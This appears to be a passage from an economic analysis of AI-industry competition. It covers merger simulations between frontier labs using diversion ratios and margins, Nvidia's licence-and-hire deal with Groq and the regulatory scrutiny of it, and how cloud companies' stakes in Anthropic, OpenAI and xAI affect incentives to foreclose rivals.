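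### Where a lab's customers would go

The 20 per cent diversion ratio is invented. If customers leave in proportion to market share, as in the simple logit model, the ratio from A to B is B's share divided by the combined share of every seller except A. With Menlo Ventures' shares of business use (32 per cent for Anthropic and 25 per cent for OpenAI), 37 per cent of customers leaving Anthropic would go to OpenAI, and 43 per cent of those leaving OpenAI would go to Anthropic. The July 2026 traffic shares of the two largest developers on OpenRouter give a ratio of no more than about 20 per cent. These estimates assume that nobody stops buying and that no two labs are especially close rivals.

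Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tested that second assumption by tracking daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025, as new models came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped sharply, while usage of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook the cheap models it might have been expected to displace, but none of them lost usage at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly taking customers from other models.

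Fradkin describes this as some of the first evidence on diversion ratios for language models, but doesn't calculate one. The launches suggest that diversion between labs is low, but it would be a mistake to take them entirely at face value.

Any customer would move to a better Claude model launched at the same price, so the fact that Claude users did so is weak evidence of where they would go if Anthropic raised the price of every Claude model. The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected usage in the same weeks, but the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free with a cap on use.

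Other findings in the same data point to easier switching. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code sent most of their traffic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second and several other models had substantial use. A programmer who has both models in the same tool can switch in seconds. Yet Claude kept its lead even though it cost $3 per million tokens read, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored lower on a coding test (60.4 per cent against 72.9). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths the tests miss, or that users may stay because of its brand or its fit with the tools. OpenRouter's users are also unusual in that they mostly use models for programming and role-play, and the data leave out ChatGPT itself and large coding tools such as Cursor.

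*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to all of 2025 and added customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the firms that used several sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the records would not show a firm's purchases of Claude elsewhere.

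Demirer and colleagues also found that no model led in every use. In most categories, including programming and health, sales were far more concentrated than in the market as a whole. Two labs could therefore be closest rivals for programmers but barely compete for translation. A merger simulation based on one average diversion ratio would then understate the price rise for programmers.

Lisk (2026) gives a newer estimate in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, using 27 weeks of data to February 2026. Lisk sorted products into open-weight and closed groups and allowed customers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. When a product's price rises by 1 per cent, sales of another product in the same group rise by 0.126 per cent on average, and sales of one in the other group rise by 0.008 per cent. Dividing these figures by the estimated response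 of the product's own sales gives rough diversion ratios of 16 per cent and 1 per cent for products of equal size. A lab with several products would recover more than 16 per cent of the lost sales. The model cannot show whether Anthropic's products are closer substitutes for OpenAI's than for Google's, because it treats all closed products as equally similar after accounting for market share.

### Margins and measured elasticities

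The simulation can start from OpenAI's overall margin, which is roughly 60 per cent on Goldstein and Salib's figures for its 2025 revenue and serving costs. This is an average over paying and free users, so the margin on the next million tokens sold to a business could be quite different.

| Margin (%) | Diversion ratio (%) | Price rise, straight-line demand (%) | Price rise, constant elasticity (%) | Cost cut that keeps prices flat (%) |
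|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 16 | 4.8 | 24 | 19 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.25 | 33 | 25 |
| 60 | 20 | 7.5 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 17 | 200 | 67 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | No limit | 100 |

The first two rows use the diversion ratios implied by Lisk's estimates, the first for a closed lab merging with an open-weight developer and the second for a merger of two closed labs. The 40 per cent rows are close to what Menlo's market shares imply for Anthropic and OpenAI. In the last row, the constant-elasticity model has no solution, because each further price rise would leave revenue unchanged and reduce the cost of serving customers. No real market behaves like that at very high prices, so the straight-line column is more believable for large changes. Its values range from almost nothing to 20 per cent.

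Estimates of price elasticity are a poor check on the margin. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model on the same day, to hold model quality constant. A host that charged 1 per cent more handled about 1.11 per cent fewer tokens. Some of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can pick the host automatically. The figure also measures how customers choose between sellers of an identical model, not how many customers Anthropic would lose to OpenAI. If a lab did face an elasticity of 1.11 and charged its most profitable price, its margin would be 90 per cent.

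Lisk's estimate for the labs' own products is lower still, about 0.78. Posted prices for individual models hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into tiers and used each tier's average price. Some of the price movement therefore comes from customers switching between models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, and assuming less outside use raises it to 1.10.

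An elasticity below one is inconsistent with a company maximising its current profit, because the company could raise its price, take in more revenue and serve fewer tokens. A standard simulation would put the cost of serving a $10 product at about minus $2.76. Lisk suggests that labs may be pricing low to win users, collect usage data and make customers dependent on their models before the market settles. If so, the formulas probably understate the effect of a merger. Two labs holding prices down to win the same customers would have less reason to do so under one owner, and the price could rise towards the short-run optimum and beyond it.

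Merger simulations have underestimated price increases before. Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, tested the standard method on the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. It predicted a median fare increase of 1.45 per cent, but a comparison of affected routes with others put the actual increase at 2.92 per cent. A neural network that learned from the data how airlines set fares, instead of assuming Bertrand competition, predicted 2.05 per cent. It could learn this because airlines compete on many routes with different numbers of rivals. The frontier labs compete in something closer to one market, with no past merger among them to learn from. Chiang and colleagues advise relying more on theory when a merger would create a market unlike any seen before.

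### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

Anyone with enough processors can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a merged lab could not buy up or shut down that competition. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten hosts. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 journal version of the earlier study) estimate that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones.

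The size of that gap is a reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. For each customer, the ceiling is the price of the open model plus what the closed model's advantages are worth to that customer, such as quality, reliability, data protection or a familiar supplier. If a closed model costs $10 and an open one with similar test scores costs $1, everyone still paying $10 values those advantages at more than $9. An increase to $10.625 would drive away only the customers who value them at less than $9.625.

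Usage data give mixed evidence on how many customers are near that point. Open-weight models went from about 25 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then back to 25 per cent in December as use of xAI's cheap closed coding model grew rapidly. Lisk found almost no switching between open and closed models in response to price over the following months. But by 20 July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone handled about 66 per cent of the traffic. Customers' responses to weekly price changes of a few per cent are evidently a poor guide to what they do over half a year when much better open models appear. The growth may also have come largely from new uses that never ran on a closed model, which would fit Ramp's finding that cheap Chinese models hadn't reduced business adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic.

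The ceiling therefore looks firm for routine work that open models already do well, and much looser for the hardest tasks. A merger could also weaken the ceiling. A lab that publishes an open-weight model, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2025, loses some sales of its own closed models and takes some from competitors. If it merged with one of those competitors, the combined company would bear both sets of lost sales, so it would have less reason to publish the next open model.

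### Shortages, new models and private deals

The formulas assume that each lab can serve everyone who wants to buy. Suppose instead that A and B have only enough compute to serve 800 units each. With the straight-line demand used earlier, both sell out at $11.25, which is above the $10.625 that the merged company would choose if it had compute to spare. The merger then has no immediate effect on price. B has no room for customers who leave A, so the merged company could not recover those sales. Demirer and colleagues found signs of such limits among hosts, whose service slowed as usage rose. The merger could still do harm later, when the merged company decides how much capacity to build. New capacity at A would take some sales from B, so the company might build less than the two labs would have built separately.

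New models complicate the forecast further. A lab that postpones a release may lose customers to its competitors, just as it does when it raises its price. If 20 of every 100 customers it loses go to its merger partner, the merged company keeps them and so loses less by postponing. It might also retire one of two overlapping product lines, which would hurt the customers who preferred it even if the price of the other stayed the same. But pooling researchers and compute might produce a better model than either lab could have trained alone. A price simulation can't measure these effects, which may matter more to customers than a 6 per cent price rise in a market where the leading model changes every few months.

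High prices might also attract new competitors. On OpenRouter, the number of companies hosting models grew from 27 in late 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 75 developers had released open-weight models by then. But the number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April to December 2025. If entry continues this way, it would do little to hold down the price of the strongest closed models.

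Large businesses often negotiate their own prices, so an average of list prices wouldn't show how a merger affects each of them. For example, a bank might value lab A's model at $100,000 a year, B's at $90,000 and Google's at $70,000, when any of them would cost $30,000 to provide. B could offer its model at cost, which would leave the bank $60,000 better off, so A can charge no more than $40,000. If A and B merge, the bank's best alternative is Google's model at cost, which would leave it $40,000 better off, so the most it can be charged for A's model rises by half, to $60,000. Another bank that prefers A's model and ranks Google's second would pay the same as before.

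### Falling costs and falling prices

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, much more steeply than the OECD's broader index. But through 2025, the average price OpenRouter users paid stayed at about $1 per million tokens read and moved up and down between $2 and $4 per million tokens written. Users kept moving to better models, which cost about as much as the previous ones had when they were new.

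A shift in which models people use can look like a price cut. Daily revenue on OpenRouter grew from about $85,000 to over $200,000 between January and April 2025, by Fradkin's estimate, while usage grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day. Revenue per million tokens therefore fell from about $1.70 to $0.80. But Fradkin valued every day's usage at April prices, so the entire fall came from people using cheaper models.

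Neither kind of average shows how much of the decline is due to competition. Some of it would have happened even under a monopoly, because chips improve and developers find ways to get the same quality from smaller models. With straight-line demand, a monopolist passes on half of any cost reduction to customers. In the worked example, A and B would pass on about 56 cents of every dollar they both saved if they stayed independent, compared with 50 cents if they merged.

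Open-weight models help to separate the two causes, since many hosts sell the same model and compete mainly on price and speed. Open-weight prices change often and tend to drift down, while closed models usually keep their launch price as long as they are on sale. Weighted by usage, the chance of a price change in a given week was 10.5 per cent for open-weight models and 0.9 per cent for closed ones. If a closed model gets cheaper to run while its price stays the same, the lab keeps the saving. Customers get their share when the lab or a competitor releases a better model at the same price.

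A merger of two closed labs might therefore never produce a visible price rise. The signs would be a higher launch price for the next model, a longer wait for it, or a widening gap between the merged lab's prices and hosts' prices for open-weight models of similar quality. The gap is the easiest to track, because the hosts' prices reflect falling costs and would be largely unaffected by the merger.

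## Nvidia's deal with Groq: gaining a rival's technology and leaders without a merger

The merger simulation fixed the cost of serving a million tokens at $5. Much of that cost is for chips, most of which Nvidia sells. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia struck a deal with Groq, a Californian start-up that designed chips for running AI models (unrelated to xAI's chatbot, Grok). Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive and keep running GroqCloud, through which developers pay to use models on its machines.

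Most press reports put the price at $20 billion, but CNA put it at $17 billion, which matches Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records a payment of $13 billion to Groq, and The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports a further $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia still owed $986 million in late July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The $3 billion difference may be pay promised to the staff who moved, which accounting rules treat as wages. Even at $17 billion, Nvidia paid about two and a half times the $6.9 billion that investors had valued all of Groq at three months earlier.

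Nvidia attributed only $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's technology in its accounts and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that accountants can't assign to an identifiable asset. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company takes over a business, and it includes the value of an experienced team. For accounting purposes, Nvidia therefore bought a business, although its cash-flow statement lists Groq separately from acquisitions. Antitrust law defines an acquisition differently, so the accounts would not decide an antitrust case.

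### What Groq's chips do

The industry calls running a trained model inference, and Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), does nothing else.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read much of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's main processors keep the model in high-bandwidth memory beside the chip. Groq's design keeps it in memory on the chip, which is much faster to read but holds very little. The first generation held 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needed about 300 chips. The design suits tasks in which delays add up, such as a spoken conversation or an agent that takes many steps one after another. It also avoids high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make.

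Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's, and one of its investors called them "meaningfully faster and cheaper", but neither source is neutral. OpenAI reportedly considered using Groq's chips for some kinds of inference, which is better evidence of a threat to Nvidia.

Competition in inference chips could lower prices greatly because Nvidia's margins are high. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, a processor that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50 per cent, the same processor would sell for $50. If processors make up half the cost of running a model, the total cost of running it would fall by a quarter.

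Customers of open-weight models would probably benefit before customers of closed models, whose prices seldom change between releases. A weaker Groq would be unlikely to raise any of these prices above their current level, but it could make them fall more slowly.

### A rival becomes a customer

Two Democratic senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), argued in a March letter to Nvidia that the company had acquired Groq "in all but name" and would entrench its dominance just as inference was becoming the larger part of AI computing. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

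Groq's actions since the deal support the senators' view that Nvidia lost a competitor. In June 2026 Groq raised $650 million to concentrate on its cloud service and said it would install Nvidia's new LPX system, which uses technology Groq invented (Groq, 2026). When it raised another $350 million in August, in a round Nvidia also planned to invest in, Groq described itself as a certified Nvidia Cloud Partner and said the money would support customers who wanted clusters of Nvidia processors. Exame's *Groq levanta US$ 350 milhões* (2026) concludes that Groq now operates in a neighbouring market and no longer threatens Nvidia directly.

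It is harder to know what Groq would have become without the deal. Groq had raised $750 million in September 2025, so it was not about to fail. But it needed customers willing to rewrite software built for Nvidia's processors, and many would not have done so. It might also have sold itself to a company with no dominant position in chips, though such a buyer would probably have paid less. At Nvidia's sales in mid-2026, a 1 per cent price cut on all its products would cost it about $3.8 billion a year, which gives it a reason to pay heavily to avoid a price war. Nvidia could also sell Groq's design to far more customers than Groq could reach, which would justify a high price even if the deal did not harm competition.

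Even if the deal had been a merger, it might have passed the usual market-share test. If Nvidia has 90 per cent of the market, a merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points only if the rival's share exceeded 0.56 per cent, which would be more than $1 billion in annual sales. The 2023 merger guidelines have separate provisions for deals that remove a potential competitor or entrench a dominant company. These fit the Groq deal better, but an agency using them would have to show what a small company was likely to become.

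Nvidia still has competitors larger than Groq. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of Amazon's own chips in Indiana and that Google is reportedly supplying chips for several of Anthropic's new data centres. The deal might also attract new competitors. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) expected investors to value d-Matrix, another inference-chip start-up, much more highly because of what Nvidia had paid for Groq. More money for start-ups lowers chip prices only if some of them stay independent long enough to sell chips in volume, which is less likely if investors are mainly hoping for a similar payout from Nvidia.

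### Who has the technology now

The strongest argument in Nvidia's favour is that it used what it bought. Nvidia announced the LPX in March 2026, less than three months after the deal, and Ross became its chief software architect, according to Converge Digest's *Targets 200 MW Capacity by 2027* (2026). FTC commissioner Mark Meador has warned that companies may hire talent just to keep it from rivals. Nvidia seems to have put Groq's engineers to work, though rivals still lost access to them.

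Because the licence is non-exclusive, Groq can in principle license the same technology to AMD or a cloud company. Warren and Blumenthal argue that the licence is worth much less to anyone else because Nvidia now employs the engineers who would improve the design. They asked Nvidia what share of Groq's staff it had hired and whether other companies could still obtain licences. According to The National Law Review, the terms of the licence are not public. A non-exclusive licence also has a legal advantage, since an exclusive one can count as an acquisition of assets that the companies must report.

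The deal rewarded Groq's backers. The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers* reports that investors received cash from Nvidia's payment, and that six months later Groq asked them to reinvest. The August funding round valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion, about half its value before the deal. That valuation warrants some caution because Groq's chairman runs Disruptive, the firm that led the round.

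Groq also remains a supplier of computing capacity. It has 13 data centres and plans to grow from 54 megawatts to more than 200 in 2027. Access may well improve for developers who want to rent fast inference, but companies that want to buy chips from someone other than Nvidia have one fewer independent designer to choose from.

### When buyers shut projects down

The best-known study of companies that buy potential rivals, *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), tracked more than 16,000 drug projects to see what happened to them after a change of owner. It counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of illness through the same biological mechanism, and compared overlapping projects with projects whose buyers had no such drug.

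Overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development. If 20 of every 100 ordinary acquired projects reached a new stage in a given year, only about 15 of every 100 overlapping ones would. The gap was widest where the buyer had few competitors or many years left on its patent, and so had more profit to protect. The study estimates from these differences that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", made to end the project.

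Suppose a new drug would earn $100 million and cost another $50 million to finish. An independent owner would finish it and make $50 million. Now suppose the drug is bought by a company that already sells a competing one, and $70 million of the new drug's earnings would come from that company's existing patients. Finishing it would add only $30 million to the buyer's earnings. After the $50 million cost, the buyer would lose $20 million, so it stops the project, and patients have one fewer treatment to choose from.

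Nvidia has the kind of market power associated with this behaviour in the drug industry, but it did not end the project. One likely reason is that customers were already waiting for more processors than Nvidia could deliver. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell an LPX without losing the sale of another processor, so its equivalent of the $70 million in the drug example would be close to zero. Nvidia would have more reason to hold back Groq's design if supply caught up with demand.

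The study's estimate should not be applied to chips as a probability. A drug project has a patented molecule and passes through trials that outsiders can follow, while a chip design is out of date within a few years unless its engineers keep improving it. Licence-and-hire deals in AI also exist largely to move people, whereas only about a fifth of the inventors in the drug study went to work for the buyer. The study measures whether projects survive, so by its measure Groq's technology would be a success even if Nvidia sold it for more than an independent Groq would have charged.

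One finding does carry over to AI. Purchases of overlapping drug projects clustered just below the size at which US law requires companies to notify the authorities. The drug companies apparently avoided review by keeping deals small, whereas licence-and-hire deals can avoid it at any size.

### The companies left behind

The National Law Review compares several earlier AI deals, including the one in which Google hired the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf. The start-ups usually survived, but in a different business:

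- **Inflection** lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. It had trained its own models for a consumer chatbot, and it turned to selling AI software to businesses.
- **Adept** lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon in June 2024. It gave up its plan to train general-purpose models and concentrated on software agents.
- **Character.AI** lost its two founders to Google in August 2024. It kept its popular chatbot app but moved towards using other developers' open-weight models.
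- **Scale**, which prepares training data for AI labs, sold 49 per cent of itself to Meta for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and its chief executive moved to Meta. OpenAI stopped working with it, Google reportedly planned to, and within weeks Scale cut 14 per cent of its staff.

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped training large models, which is where they had competed with their buyers, much as Groq moved from designing chips to renting out computing. The deals may not have caused all of this, since the cost of training was rising fast in 2024 and some of these companies might have stopped anyway. Scale had a different problem. Its customers competed with Meta and did not want a supplier that Meta partly owned.

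### What US regulators have done

US officials have criticised such deals more often than they have acted against them. The FTC reportedly asked Amazon about Adept in 2024, and the Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025, but neither agency brought a case. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to look very closely" at these deals and might issue guidance, according to Mondaq. The acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, called them a "red flag" in March.

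On 9 September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust review of the Groq deal. According to the report, as carried by the Indian Express, the department opened the inquiry shortly after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Nvidia's spokesman said the deal was good for innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. The Times's two sources said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. By late November the department had taken no public action.

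The inquiry reportedly concerns whether Nvidia should have notified the government before closing the deal. The price was more than 130 times the $126.4 million notification threshold then in force, but the notification rules do not normally cover licence-and-hire deals. Warren and Blumenthal point to a federal regulation that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid notification and to look at the substance of the deal. The department would have to show that Nvidia chose this structure to avoid notification.

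Section 7 of the Clayton Act separately governs whether the deal harmed competition, and it covers acquisitions of assets as well as shares. David Wong argued in the Yale Law Journal that a start-up's core team can be such an asset, so hiring it may be an illegal acquisition even if the start-up stays independent. Courts have not yet ruled on that argument. If they accepted it, they would have to distinguish these deals from ordinary recruitment, since engineers are free to change jobs and antitrust law generally encourages companies to compete for them.

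The maximum fine for failing to notify was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A full year of fines would come to $19 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid. Prior review would have given the department at least 30 days to examine the deal while Ross and his colleagues still worked for Groq, and longer if it asked for more information.

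## Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs and SpaceX's merger with xAI

Groq went from competing with Nvidia to buying from it, but the leading labs have a more complicated relationship with their suppliers. The cloud companies that rent chips to these labs may also own shares in them, resell their models and sell competing models. These stakes don't change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but they can affect which labs get compute and what they pay for it.

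### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, it gained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI eventually needed more compute than Microsoft could provide, and in October 2025 the two companies loosened their agreement. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that deal, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. By September 2026 the stake had fallen to about 24 per cent, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*, which draws on Microsoft's filing for that quarter.

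OpenAI also said it would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon has since invested the full amount and holds roughly 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites a July report in the Financial Times.

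Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud company, although they still appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

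OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. Microsoft took in about $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its total revenue. It does not disclose how much of the $10 billion was revenue share and how much was rent for Azure.

Microsoft and OpenAI have become less closely tied since 2019. Microsoft's exclusivity ended largely because the company couldn't supply enough compute on its own, and OpenAI's customers can now choose from more cloud providers.

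### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of it and Google 13.4 per cent. Their shares carry no votes. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and Amazon has no board seat. Amazon also holds notes that would lift its stake to 23.6 per cent if fully converted. The terms allow conversion only while the stake is 12 per cent or less, but Amazon can waive that limit.

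Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that it has also promised Microsoft $44.9 billion. Microsoft was among the companies that bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering.

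Some of the suppliers' funding depends on Anthropic's growth. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic IPO*). Google can link $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to contracts Anthropic published with its IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the targets and the chip prices, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays more or less than other customers.

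The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's Claude models to many customers through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and keep a fee. These sales rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, then fell to about 40 per cent in the third quarter. The third-quarter share is calculated from the 44 per cent share over the first nine months of 2026 and Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter.

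Anthropic paid resellers $2.7 billion more in fees in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while its sales through the three clouds came to about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies received nearly all of that increase, they kept about a third of what customers paid.

### xAI inside SpaceX

In February 2026, Elon Musk merged his rocket company SpaceX with xAI, which he also controlled. SpaceX went public in June. xAI now has no separate shareholders, and a single management team decides how to divide SpaceX's compute between its own models and outside customers.

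Anthropic is one of those customers. According to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude anthropic files for an ipo*, an early contract for capacity at Colossus, xAI's data centre, was worth up to $45 billion. Either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to the same source. By the time of its share offering, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX.

SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are negotiating an all-stock merger and may settle terms by the end of the year or in early 2027, although the talks could take longer, according to Faridi (2026) in *SpaceX And Tesla Merger Could Be Finalized By Year-End*. SpaceX is worth more than $1.9 trillion and Tesla about $1.5 trillion.

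A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would need the support of independent committees at both companies, both boards, and Musk as SpaceX's controlling shareholder (de Boer, *SpaceX and Tesla Could Announce Blockbuster Merger as Soon as December*). Tesla's shareholders would probably vote as well. Estimates of Musk's voting power in the combined company range from 56 per cent to 74 per cent, with the higher figure coming from Parekh's *AI* (2026). The actual figure will depend on the deal's structure, the share exchange ratio and the shares' voting rights. Another obstacle is that SpaceX has American defence contracts while Tesla has a large factory in China (Spider's Web, *Elon Musk chce stworzyć megakorporację. Tesla i SpaceX staną się jednym*, 2026).

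A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would not reduce the number of frontier labs, since Tesla doesn't sell a frontier model. But Tesla needs compute for its self-driving cars and humanoid robots, and as part of the merged company it could compete with Anthropic for SpaceX's capacity. The two companies already plan a joint chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, which could eventually make them less dependent on outside chipmakers.

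| Supplier | Lab | Supplier's stake | Lab's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 24% | $250 billion (agreed October 2025) |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Shares bought at the public offering | $44.9 billion |
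| SpaceX | xAI | Full ownership | None needed |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | No known stake | Up to $120.5 billion |

### When cutting off a rival pays

Whether foreclosure is profitable depends largely on how much of the favoured lab the supplier owns. Suppose a cloud company makes a profit of 40 a year renting compute to lab R and owns part of lab F. If it stopped serving R, some of R's customers would move to F, raising F's profit by 60.

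With a 27 per cent stake in F, cutting off R would bring the cloud company about 16 through its shares and lose it 40 in rent, so it would keep serving R. If it owned all of F, it would gain 60 and lose 40, so it would profit from cutting R off. The break-even stake is 40 divided by 60, or about 67 per cent, far above any cloud company's stake in an outside lab today.

The cloud company can do this without votes in F, because it decides whom to sell compute to and its incentive depends on its share of F's profit. Votes matter for a different harm, in which the cloud company makes F buy compute only from it.

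A shortage of compute makes foreclosure much more attractive. The calculation so far assumes that the machines R uses would stand idle if R were cut off. If other customers are waiting and would bring in a profit of 30 for the same machines, cutting R off costs only 10, and any stake above 17 per cent makes it worthwhile. The cloud company could also keep serving R at a higher price. The table shows the smallest profit from R at which it would do so.

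| Share of F | Gain from cutting R off | Least it would accept from R, spare compute | Least it would accept from R, shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 24% | 14.4 | 14.4 | 44.4 |
| 27% | 16.2 | 16.2 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 90 |

A cloud company with a 24 per cent stake would serve R at today's price of 40 if it had spare compute, but would want more in a shortage. A full owner would want more than twice as much.

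These figures assume that R cannot get compute elsewhere. If R could replace half of the lost compute and so lost half as many customers, F would gain 30 instead of 60. Even a cloud company that owned all of F would then lose 10 by cutting R off if it had spare compute.

Contracts also discourage cloud companies from cutting off AI labs. Anthropic can leave its Amazon agreement only if Amazon commits a material breach. Refusing to supply Anthropic would presumably be such a breach and would put at least $110 billion of Amazon's business at risk.

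A cloud company has less reason to cut off a rival AI lab if it owns part of that lab. Google owns all of Gemini and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic. Suppose it earns 40 from serving Anthropic, and that cutting Anthropic off would add 60 to Gemini's profit but reduce Anthropic's by 100. Google would lose the 40 and another 13.4 through its shares, leaving a gain of only 6.6 before counting the fees it would also lose on Claude sales. With a stake above 20 per cent, it would lose money.

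The same shares slightly weaken price competition. If Google were one of the two labs in the merger simulation and owned 13.4 per cent of the other, its most profitable price would rise from $10 to about $10.07, or 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent after a full merger. Anthropic would have no similar reason to raise its price, because it owns no part of Google.

SpaceX is a useful test of the theory because it owns a lab outright and still rents compute to a competitor, Anthropic. It probably does so because few of Anthropic's customers would switch to xAI's models if Claude became slower or scarcer. If only 20 of the 60 in the example would reach xAI, SpaceX would do better to keep renting out the compute. That could change if xAI's models improved enough to attract those customers, and a contract with a short notice period would then give Anthropic little protection.

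### One markup instead of two

Common ownership can also lower prices. When a cloud company and a lab are separately owned, the customer pays a profit margin to both, and each company sets its margin without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

Suppose a lab sells 1,000 units at $10 and loses 200 units of sales for every dollar it adds to the price. It pays a cloud company $5 a unit for compute that costs the cloud company $3 to provide. The lab earns $5,000 and the cloud company $2,000. If one company owned both, its cost per unit would be $3 and its most profitable price would be $9. It would sell 1,200 units and earn $7,200, which is $200 more than the two companies earn separately, and customers would pay 10 per cent less.

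A contract can achieve much of this without a merger. If the cloud company charges a large fixed sum and then only $3 for each unit, the lab will choose the $9 price on its own. Anthropic's minimum commitments have a similar effect. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, an extra hour of compute adds nothing to its bill, so it has no reason to include the cloud company's margin in the price of that hour's output. These contracts have therefore already removed part of the markup that deeper ownership would eliminate.

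Revenue sharing has the opposite effect. If a lab must hand over 20 per cent of its revenue, it keeps $8 of a $10 price but still pays $5 to serve the customer. With the same demand as before, its most profitable price rises to $10.625. The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reduces this effect. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap whatever it charges, its total payment is fixed and should not influence its prices.

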